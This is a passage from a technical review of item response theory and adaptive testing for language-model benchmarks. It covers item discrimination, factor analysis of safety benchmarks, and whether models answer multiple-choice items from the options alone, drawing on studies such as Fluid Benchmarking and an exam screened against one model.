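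Poor estimation could explain such a low figure, since discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty. To check this, Dhar and colleagues split the models into two groups, refitted the curves in the same language, and report strong agreement between the groups. This suggests that an item can have a repeatable discrimination in English and a different one in Swahili. A translation may make a term ambiguous or a distractor implausible, and models also differ in how well they read each language. A tester who translates a probe should re-estimate discrimination in the new language.

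The agreement on the guessing parameter needs some caution because it was as high for the mathematics problems, which have no options to guess from, as for MMLU. As with HumanEval, the parameter probably captures some of what weak models can do, so its stability may partly reflect the stability of difficulty.

Dhar and colleagues also traced the instability to particular items rather than to whole languages. For each language, they used the items with the most stable difficulty to align its scale with the English one, then tested whether any other item had become easier or harder than this alignment predicted. A tester can therefore screen a translated probe and remove or reword the items that shifted.

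They then kept the most informative half of the items under each curve and compared the ranking of models on that half with the ranking on the full test. For models whose answers were not used in the fit, the median correlation on MMLU was 1.00 with the one-parameter curve, 0.83 with the two-parameter curve and 0.69 with the three-parameter curve. A correlation of 1.00 is surprisingly high for half of a small set of questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The direction of the gap makes sense because information grows with the square of discrimination, so selecting the items with the highest information tends to select those whose discrimination the fit has overestimated. On the mathematics problems, where each set was larger, the correlation was at least 0.95 with all three curves.

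### Getting more from each model

A tester who cannot find more models can try to learn more from each one, but asking the same model again is of limited help. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) explains that repeating questions may reduce the noise in a model's answers but does not add independent test-takers.

Their alternative uses the probability that a model assigns to the key. Suppose two models both choose the right option, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.40. A right-or-wrong score gives each of them 1, whereas Takayama and Shimizu record 0.95 and 0.40. They fit the two-parameter curve with the same loss as PSN-IRT but let y be any number between 0 and 1, which is called a fractional-response model. They can also include models that output only final answers, with y equal to 0 or 1, so open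 and closed models are on the same scale.

Takayama and Shimizu tested the method on simulated data. Adding models with known probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding the same kind of models with right-or-wrong answers. Adding right-or-wrong answers to a sample of precise probabilities could make the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier answers equal weight.

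It is less clear how much a real tester would gain. The simulation generated probabilities that varied less around the item's curve than right-or-wrong answers do, and Takayama and Shimizu say they chose this variance instead of measuring it on real models. A real model may know an obscure fact because one document in its training data happened to mention it. Its probability for that item then departs from the curve, and only testing other models, not recording the probability more exactly, can average out such accidents. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one option every time, its probabilities also add almost nothing beyond its right-or-wrong score.

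The two-parameter curve also lacks a guessing parameter, which is a weakness on multiple-choice items. It predicts that a very weak model will give the correct option a probability near zero, but a model with no knowledge of the answer that spreads its probability evenly over four options gives the correct one 0.25.

The two kinds of answer must also measure the same thing if they are to be combined. The method assumes that a model's average probability for the key equals its chance of answering correctly in text. This is false for a model like Gemma-7b-Inst, whose text answers on MMLU were far more accurate than its first-token choices. Takayama and Shimizu had the same problem when they combined MMLU probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong results from HELM, a separate evaluation project. The estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two sources. Before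 merging such records, a tester should run some of the models both ways, with the same prompts, and measure the shift.

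## Choosing the most informative questions for each model

A question gives the most information about models whose ability is close to its difficulty, so no fixed set of questions suits every model equally well. Adaptive testing, a method from educational assessment, chooses each question based on the model's answers so far. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues applied it to language models and found that short adaptive tests gave better rankings and steadier scores than random samples of questions. Adaptive tests are more efficient, but they still measure the same ability as the original benchmark, which may be a mixture of skills or largely reflect model size.

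### The adaptive loop

Before an adaptive test begins, the tester needs the difficulty b and discrimination a of every available item, which come from the answers of models tested earlier. The test then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the new model's ability θ from its answers so far.
2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at that θ, and select the item with the most.
3. Give the item to the model and mark its answer right or wrong.
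4. Stop if the test has reached its planned length or the standard error of θ is small enough. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Before the first answer, the estimate comes from a prior, an assumption about which abilities are likely. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the tester has items at every level of difficulty, all with a = 1.5. The first item has b = 0. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.49, so the second item has b = 0.49. The estimate then falls to 0.13 if the second answer is wrong or rises to 0.87 if it is right. Later answers move the estimate less. Its standard error falls from 1 to about 0.29 after 20 items and 0.15 after 80.

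Because the items are chosen to match each model's ability, weak and strong models all get about half of them right. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that the share of correct answers on these items therefore need not be close to the pass rate on the full benchmark. The tester has to report θ or use the item curves to convert it into an expected score on the full benchmark.

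### Fluid Benchmarking compared with random and fixed subsets

Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate set of two-parameter curves for each benchmark, using the answers of 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They left out fine-tuned and merged models because groups of near-copies could distort the fit. They also left out the models they planned to test and close relatives of those models, since including them would have made the evaluation circular. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) shows that this problem arises whenever the answers of the models being compared help to choose the items.

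Hofmann and colleagues used six models with public checkpoints (copies saved during training), ranging in size from Pythia-2.8B to K2-65B. They evaluated 61 to 94 checkpoints of each model on ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and WinoGrande (commonsense puzzles about pronouns).

They measured validity by checking whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same ability. They paired ARC with MMLU, and HellaSwag with WinoGrande. To measure variance, they added up the sizes of all the rises and falls in a model's score during training and divided the sum by the net change from start to finish. A score that climbs steadily gives a ratio of about 1. The table gives the averages, and lower is better throughout.

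| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items | Variation, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability θ | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, ability θ | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The middle row separates the effect of replacing accuracy with θ from the effect of adaptive selection. With 100 items, using θ brings most of the improvement in ranking, from 16.9 to 10.6, and adaptive selection improves it by a further 1.9. Adaptive selection brings most of the improvement in variation. With 500 items, all three methods rank the models about equally well. On MMLU, the adaptive test beat random sampling on both measures with a fiftieth of the items.

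It is uncertain how much adaptive items reduce the variation, because the measure divides by a model's net change over training. If a model stays near the guessing rate throughout, that change is close to zero and the result is huge. This is probably why accuracy on the full benchmarks has a variation of 23.8, more than double the figure for 500 random items, even though a full benchmark has less sampling noise. On MMLU, where weak models stay near guessing for much of their training, 100 adaptive items reduced the variation from 49.7 to 6.3. On HellaSwag, it fell from 3.8 to 2.0. The variation fell on all six benchmarks.

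Two earlier methods, tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025), also use IRT to shorten benchmarks, but they give every model the same items. According to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), tinyBenchmarks groups items with similar fitted parameters and keeps one representative of each group, while metabench divides the range of abilities into bins and keeps the most informative item for each bin. In the comparison by Hofmann and colleagues, metabench used an average of 143 items per benchmark and had a rank distance of 8.7, against 8.6 for an adaptive test of the same length. A good fixed test can therefore rank models almost as well as an adaptive one, but metabench's scores were less steady, with a variation of 17.9 against 5.5.

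A tester who only wants to predict a model's score on the full benchmark may not need IRT. Bowyer and colleagues chose questions that were informative about the total score but overlapped little, then used a form of regression to predict the total from the answers. With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, their predictions had smaller errors than those of tinyBenchmarks. They also note that metabench needs answers from many models to fit its curves well. But the regression method predicts only a score on one benchmark, whereas IRT puts models that answered different questions on a common scale.

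That scale also lets a tester stop early. In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues ended each test once the standard error of θ fell below the average gap between neighboring models on the leaderboard. For OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag, this took around 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through, so a fixed length would have been too long at some checkpoints and too short at others.

Adaptive testing works less well for a model stronger than all the models used to fit the item parameters. The fit assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the earlier models solved. A stronger model soon reaches these items, which the test cannot rank by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the curves regularly with newer models.

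### Choosing a curve for 192 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested adaptive selection on a larger and newer set of models. They collected answers from 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, harmless requests that it should answer, and questions that test truthfulness. They estimated the item parameters from three quarters of the models and tested the method on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits.

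On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. They also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. But the advantage shrank as the tests grew longer, and with 50 items, random samples estimated the score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection uses the most informative items first, so later ones add less, while a random sample becomes more representative of the full benchmark as it grows. The method is most useful when answers are slow or expensive to obtain or grade.

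Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all four logistic curves before choosing the two-parameter one. The one-parameter curve, which gives every item the same discrimination, fitted the data badly because the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. Adding a guessing parameter improved the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, on only one benchmark, and adding an upper limit improved it on none. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, was best for the one-parameter curve on seven of the eight benchmarks. The researchers set this result aside because the discriminations clearly differ. Even so, the result suggests that about 170 models may be too few to measure each discrimination well.

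The case against a guessing parameter, which sets a floor on the probability of a correct answer, may not apply to multiple-choice knowledge items. Most of the safety items require free-text answers, so a model has no options to guess from. A floor helped only on HarmBench, perhaps because its automated judge was lenient on some items. Lucky guesses are common on four-option items, so a curve without a floor tends to overstate how much a hard item reveals about a weak model.

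Guessing also changes which item is most informative. With a = 1.5 and c = 0.25, information peaks for an item about 0.2 units easier than the model's ability, where the model has a 68% chance of success. An adaptive test that ignores guessing will therefore choose items that are slightly too hard. The loss may be modest, since Hofmann and colleagues beat random selection on five benchmarks that allow guessing, even though they used the two-parameter curve, which ignores it. Estimating c for each item is difficult, but a tester can instead fix it at one divided by the number of options, as Sander Land and Daniel Bikel did when estimating model abilities in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

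Selecting the items with the highest estimated discrimination also favors items whose estimates are high by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by splitting the models in half and fitting the curves separately to each half. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Only 28% remained on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

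Priors on the item parameters reduced the problem by pulling extreme estimates toward the average unless the data strongly supported them. The share of discrimination that remained rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Because information depends on a², the gain in information is larger than these figures suggest. An item that keeps 28% of its discrimination has about 8% of the peak information the first fit predicted, while an item that keeps 68% has about 46%.

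The fitted curves also give the probability of a whole pattern of answers, so a tester can flag improbable patterns, such as a model failing easy items while passing hard ones.

### When a benchmark measures more than one ability

A single θ can hide differences between models that matter to the tester. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives an example from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two models built on Llama-3-70B scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a gap of seven answers in 5,761, but one did better on an adjective-ordering task and the other on a logical deduction task. If an adaptive test drew most of its items from one of these tasks, the models' ranking would depend largely on that task.

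The safety benchmarks conflict more seriously. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each model on each of the eight benchmarks, then used factor analysis to look for fewer underlying abilities that could explain the correlations. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench also refused more of those in SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. The same models did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. This shows that much of what HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward is a general readiness to refuse.

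One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so no single ability could represent both. The case for a third factor is weaker because, although adding it raised one standard measure of fit above the usual threshold, other criteria selected two factors. The researchers consider only the conclusion that there are "at least two" robust.

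Combining opposed abilities also makes a score harder to estimate. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks pointed in the same direction, the correlation rose to 0.96. A tester should check that the parts of a probe don't measure opposed abilities before choosing items from it.

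Multidimensional IRT estimates several abilities at once from the answers to individual items. With two abilities, the two-parameter curve becomes

P(θ₁, θ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − β)))

where a₁ and a₂ show how strongly the item depends on each ability, and β sets its overall difficulty. Suppose an item has a₁ = 1.5, a₂ = 0.5 and β = 0. A model with abilities of 1 and −1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and so does a model with abilities of 0 and 2. Only items with other combinations of a₁ and a₂ can tell the two models apart.

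*BenchMIRT*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), applies this approach to the answers of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ai2 did not specify what any benchmark measured, and the fit produced two main abilities, which Ai2 interprets as general reasoning and safety. Scores on BBQ, a social bias test usually counted as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model failed to follow the question, rather than that it relied on a stereotype.

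The result is less helpful for separating knowledge from reasoning. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that tests both, correlated at 0.97 with the reasoning ability. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, correlated at −0.89 with it, because the scoring treats lack of knowledge as the desired result. Six of the 16 benchmarks tested general reasoning and ten tested safety, so the fit found these two abilities, as one would expect. Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks might reveal other abilities. If the set had included several tests of obscure facts and several of pure logic, the fit might well have found knowledge as a separate ability.

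BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average score on the benchmark. Keeping only the most useful 10% of questions gave nearly the same ability estimates. But the average score was slightly better at ranking models by their performance on held-out questions. Multidimensional IRT therefore seems more valuable for finding out what a question measures than for ranking models.

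### Ability and model size

Kearns used 4,395 models and 19 BBH tasks to test whether the dominant factor behind benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance shared across tasks. Parameter count accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor.

Model size explains only part of the correlation between tasks. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted. Models that do well for their size on one task still tend to do well for their size on others, perhaps because of better training data. A tester can also account for size in a knowledge probe by comparing models of similar size, or by checking whether a model scores higher than its size predicts.

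Kearns then fitted a model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. The three largest factors now explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns had also put the scores on a logistic scale, and a version with this adjustment but without size gave almost the same split, so including size probably had little to do with the change. Size still accounted for 38 to 55% of the variation in each of these factors. The new model predicted scores on held-out tasks somewhat better than an existing method based on size and benchmark scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study gives good evidence that an estimated ability can be largely a proxy for size, but does not provide a reliable way to remove the influence of size.

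### Selecting items can preserve a shared flaw

The main objection to selecting items by information is that discrimination (a) measures agreement with the rest of the test. The fit estimates both θ and discrimination from the same items, so an item gets a high a when models that do well on the other items tend to answer it correctly. If most items share a flaw, another item with that flaw will appear highly informative.

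A short test can agree closely with the full benchmark without measuring knowledge, so close agreement is not evidence that either test measures it. Suppose 70% of a benchmark's items contain a cue that gives away the correct answer, while the other 30% require knowledge. Suppose also that skill at using cues is unrelated to knowledge, that the two vary equally among models, and that the test is long enough for luck to average out. The total score then correlates at 0.92 with skill at using cues and at 0.39 with knowledge. The items with cues will tend to have higher discriminations, so the selection will favor them. A short test made only of these items would still correlate at 0.92 with the full benchmark, even though it measures no knowledge.

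Hofmann and colleagues observed a related effect when they fitted a single ability to all six benchmarks. During training, Amber-6.7B became less accurate on TruthfulQA, but its ability as estimated from the TruthfulQA items rose. The fit had given more weight to the items that followed the general trend of improvement, which hid the model's decline in truthfulness. Fitting each benchmark separately avoided this, but it would not help if two kinds of item within the same benchmark conflicted.

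One reply is that adaptive tests also predict results on other benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues included this in their measure of validity, and a flaw peculiar to MMLU would not have improved predictions of ARC. But both are multiple-choice tests, so the same guessing habits could help on both, and larger models are likely to do better on both. The check also needs a second benchmark for the same ability, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that it makes little sense for safety benchmarks because they cover different kinds of harm.

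The method also avoids many faulty items. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on a version of MMLU in which people had marked the errors. A random test of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled items on average, and an adaptive one contained 0.01. If the key is wrong, strong models are often marked wrong, which lowers the item's discrimination. Land and Bikel used this to find errors. For each item, they compared a curve on which stronger models choose the key more often with one on which stronger models choose it less often. Of the 200 items that most favored the second curve, 95% were mislabeled, according to a consensus of strong models.

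Both results concern items that conflict with the ranking of models, but the objection is about flawed items that agree with it. If strong models are better at exploiting a cue, items that contain the cue will pass these checks. Land and Bikel also had to exclude the 8% of items on which every generative model gave the same answer, so an item about a misconception that all the models share will drop out of the fit.

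Comparing model families can reveal flaws in items that help some models more than others. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for items on which models from different families performed similarly after accounting for overall ability. The researchers divided the models by owner, used one half to select the items and scored the other half on them. In four of five benchmarks, 30.9 to 47.1% of pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other changed order, 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points more than with random subsets of the same length. The overall rankings remained stable, so the result mainly undermines claims about very small score differences.

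None of these checks can rule out a flaw that helps every model family but helps the strongest models most. Such a flaw produces the same pattern of answers as ability, so a tester has to change the questions to detect it, for example by hiding the stem and seeing whether the models can still choose the key.

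## Answering correctly when the question is hidden

A tester can check whether the options of a multiple-choice item reveal the key by hiding the question and asking the model to choose from the options alone. If the options contain no clues, this choices-only accuracy should be close to chance. On many popular benchmarks it is well above chance, so the options carry information about the key. But the model may be using knowledge of the subject rather than a superficial cue, and it may not rely on either when it can see the question.

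### Three explanations tested in 2024

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models, the largest of which was Llama 2 70B, on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag without showing them the questions. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline of always choosing the most common letter. Llama 2 reached an accuracy of 0.585 on HellaSwag, 0.33 above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote its distractors, so a difference in style may have revealed which answers were correct.

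One possible explanation is that the models had memorized the answers. To test this, the researchers showed the question but replaced all four options with copies of the key, blanked them or removed them. A model could then give the right letter only by remembering it. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. This is good evidence that they had not memorized the letters, but a model that remembered the key's text without its letter would also have failed.

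The models may instead have noticed patterns in the options. Some patterns are visible in a single option, such as the word "always", and others are visible only when options are compared, such as one even number among three odd ones. The researchers asked the models to judge each option separately, which prevents comparison. This lowered accuracy on ARC and MMLU, so the models had probably been comparing options. But on HellaSwag, two models did better when they judged each option alone.

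The last explanation was that the models worked out the missing question. When asked to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it, they did about as well on ARC and MMLU as with the plain choices-only prompt. The researchers read 50 ARC cases in which Llama 2 had answered correctly this way. In 43, one of the options answered the invented question, and in 18 of those the question meant the same as the original. Inferring the question therefore explains some of the successes but leaves many unexplained.

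### Exploiting a cue and inferring the question

If the options are Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Nice, a model may guess that the question asks for the capital of France and choose Paris. If the guess is right, the model has shown that it knows the fact the item tests. A model that chooses an option because it is the longest has not shown this knowledge, but a correct answer counts the same towards the choices-only score in both cases.

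Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tried to separate the two by reading newer models' written reasoning. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. All scored well above chance without seeing the questions, and GPT-5 reached 0.557 on ARC. In a sample of 180 ARC answers from three models, the reasoning included superficial cues, but also facts about the options, guesses at the question and elimination of false statements. When a model guessed at the question and chose the correct answer, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, the figures were 9% and 13%.

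Written reasoning may not reveal what determined a choice. The researchers checked this partly by planting clues, such as a duplicate of the key, and found that the models either mentioned the clue or changed their answer. They treat the reasoning only as "soft evidence". Changing the item tests this more directly. In one ARC question, the options for best demonstrating an exothermic reaction, which releases heat, are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle. This is a single case, but it shows that the original choice depended on the cue.

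*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automates the distinction. It flags an item only if models choose the key without seeing the question and the question they infer differs from the original.

### What training on the options reveals

A prompted model has to find clues without being trained to use the ones that work on a particular benchmark. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the key from the options alone, in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They used a benchmark's own training set if it had one, and otherwise trained on half of the test items and evaluated on the other half. The last column of the table shows their results after the correction for guessing.

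| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (two options) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

With the question hidden, the keys in MMLU-Pro are easier to pick out than those in MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of four, which should make guessing harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional distractors, and text from a different author can be recognizable. In one item, the key stands out because it is a much longer list than any of the distractors. In another, the key is "0" and the other nine options all have the unit J/K.

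These accuracies are lower bounds on how well it is possible to separate keys from distractors. If one classifier reaches 83%, the options must contain at least enough information for 83%, and a better classifier might find more. With two options in random order, the best possible accuracy is

A = (1 + D)/2

where D is the total variation distance between the two arrangements, key first and distractor first. It is 0 if the arrangements are statistically identical and 1 if it is always possible to tell them apart. An accuracy of 0.83 therefore implies that D is at least 0.66. A classifier at chance would prove much less, since it might simply have failed to find a cue that was there. Chandak and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, an older and smaller model. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU but learned nothing on the ten-option benchmarks.

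A model prompted with only the options may use less of the information in them than a model trained to answer from them. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the options, and 41% after training. The two methods can also rank benchmarks differently. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to reduce flaws that let models answer from the options alone. Without the question, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher.

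A stronger model can outscore the trained classifier without any training for the task, so the classifier's score isn't an upper limit. In tests by Balepur and colleagues (2025), GPT-5 Mini scored about 49% on MMLU without the question, ten points more than the trained Qwen3-4B. A stronger model knows more about the subject and may be better at working out the hidden question.

### Whether models rely on the options when they can see the question

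A model that can answer correctly without the question may still use the question when it is there. Srikanth and Rudinger argued this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second text follows from a first, where a model can often guess the answer from the second text alone. When they edited the first text so that the correct answer changed, models that saw both texts could change their answers to match.

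Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, applied the idea to multiple-choice tests with a contrast set of paired items that have the same options but different correct answers. In one pair, both items offer "the sun" and "the rain", and each option is correct for one of the questions. A model that ignores the questions will choose the same option both times and get exactly one right, so it cannot beat 50%.

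Writing new items might have introduced new cues, so they searched 7,611 existing questions from six science and commonsense benchmarks. They linked two questions if the correct answer to each was nearly equivalent to a distractor in the other. They then used an algorithm to find the largest set of links in which no question appeared twice. This gave 820 questions, and three annotators judged their distractors more plausible than randomly chosen ones.

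Balepur and Rudinger tested twelve open models from six families on the original test and the contrast set. Most had scored above chance on the original when they saw only the answer options. Models that relied on the options much more than others did should have ranked lower on the contrast set. But the two rankings were nearly the same, with a Kendall's τ of 0.88 when the prompt had five solved examples and 0.91 when it had ten. Only four of the 66 pairs of models changed order in the first case, and three in the second. They conclude that no model's rank was due mainly to choices-only shortcuts.

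This is strong evidence about rankings but weaker evidence about scores. If every model gained five points from cues, they would all lose those points on the contrast set and their order would stay the same. The selection may have favored items with weak cues, because each key had to be plausible enough to serve as a distractor elsewhere. The models were also from 2024 or earlier and answered without writing out any reasoning.

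Later and broader tests give a more mixed picture. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, examined more tasks and found that models with the full input may still rely on part of it, depending on the task and the data. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared multiple-choice and free-text answers from 27 models on 15 benchmarks. For each model they calculated

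E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

where A_MC is its accuracy with k options and A_FT its accuracy without them. The bracket is the score it would get by answering what it can unaided and guessing the rest. With four options, a model that scores 0.60 unaided should reach 0.70, so a score of 0.80 gives an E of 0.10. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options gained significantly more than guessing would explain. If models had to reason before seeing the options, multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to free-text accuracy. Raman and colleagues call E "exploitation", but it also includes answers that a model recognizes and cannot recall, which is a form of knowledge.

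### A law exam screened against one model

An obvious remedy is to delete every item that a model can answer without seeing the question. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 four-option items from a Ukrainian exam for appellate judge candidates. One item asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The key is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions", which is not a legal phrase. A model that knows the Civil Code can reject this distractor without seeing the question.

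Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, the options of each item without the question, in eight random orders. It chose the correct answer 38.3% of the time. Its successes were concentrated in certain items, and it got 1,419 of them right all eight times, where chance would predict 0.2. Crude cues explain little of this, since always choosing the option with the most words scores only 30.1%. Searching for the options in Ukrainian legislation doesn't work either, with an accuracy of 12.8%.

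Ovcharov removed every item that Haiku 4.5 got right at least five times out of eight, along with nine that had too few readable answers. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.204 without the question, below the chance level of 0.25, but GPT-5.6 scored 0.515 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.320. In November 2026, Ovcharov tested five more models, along with GPT-4o as a control, and two of the five also did well.

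Some scores above chance come from a model's preference for one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of the items, and A was correct on 29% of them. To correct for this, Ovcharov multiplied the share of items where a model chose each letter by the share where that letter was correct, then added the four products. The sum is the accuracy that the preference alone would produce.

| Model | Choices-only accuracy | Expected from position habit | Difference |
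|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.274 | 0.243 | +0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.232 | 0.246 | −0.014 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for screening) | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 |

Of the 18 models not used in the screening, only the first four in the table score more than 0.031 above what their position habit alone would give. Without the correction for position habit, Llama 3.1 8B would seem to get more information from the options than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

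Shuffling the options does not solve the problem, because it averages out a model's preference for certain positions but leaves the wording of the options unchanged. On 400 of the remaining items, Ovcharov placed the key in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores what the options say must average 0.25 over the four positions, however strong its preference, because its accuracy with the key at each letter is the rate at which it chooses that letter, and those rates add up to 1. Nova Pro averaged 0.27, which is consistent with chance, while Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.36 and GPT-5.6 averaged 0.50. Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred the last position, so it found the key 65.0% of the time at D but only 12.2% of the time at A.

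The exam and its keys have been public since July 2024, so the strong models may have seen them in training. To test this, Ovcharov hid one distractor in each of 406 items and asked three models to reproduce it, which nobody could do from knowledge of the law alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so some exposure is likely. But when the question was hidden, these two models were no more likely to choose the key on items whose distractor they had nearly reproduced than on others. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain their correct answers without the question. The test did not include GPT-5.6, so it provides only indirect evidence about that model.

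The screening found items that are easy to answer without the question. On a sample of the rejected items, 11 of 12 other models had choices-only accuracies between 0.518 and 0.789. It missed others because it kept the items on which Haiku 4.5 preferred a distractor, and a model that knows the law better can recognize the key on many of those. Screening with several strong models, as Ovcharov recommends, would remove more, but it could also remove sound items because the models know the subject well. Even with the question visible, Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on the rejected items (0.905) than on those that remained (0.740).

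Rewriting the distractors didn't produce a neutral test either. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet 4.6's choices-only accuracy fell from 0.386 to 0.168, below the 0.25 expected by chance. A test-taker could exploit this by ruling out the model's choice, but guessing among the other three options would succeed only (1 − 0.168)/3 = 27.7% of the time, slightly above chance. The new items are therefore less exploitable than the old ones, although Ovcharov considers them equally exploitable.

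The options on another exam did not reveal the answers. In 1,655 items from LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams, every option refers to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.228 without the questions, and 0.808 and 0.642 with them. Ovcharov attributes the difference between the exams to the format, since these options contain no legal content for a model to recognize. The explanation is convincing, although the comparison involves only two exams. The format also changes what an item measures, because the model has to judge several statements to earn one point.

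### What this means for the guessing parameter

Testers often fix the guessing parameter c at one divided by the number of options, as Kearns does when modeling whole subtasks. Choices-only accuracy can't simply replace this value, because c is a single floor shared by every model, and choices-only accuracy on the screened law items ranged from about 0.20 to 0.52 across models. The weaker models were close to 0.25, so the usual value of c describes them well, but it is too low for the strong models.

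Suppose a weak model knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option items and a strong one knows 60%. If both guess blindly on the rest, they score 0.40 and 0.70. If the strong model instead uses cues in the options to get half of its unknown items right, it scores 0.80. The gap grows from 0.30 to 0.40, and a fitted curve will tend to represent this as higher discrimination, not as a higher floor. A normal estimate of the floor, c, therefore does not show that an item is free of cues. Nor does a high estimate prove that cues are present, since *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) warns that the floor may also reflect memorization, the prompt or a preference for certain answers.

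### When subtraction is wrong

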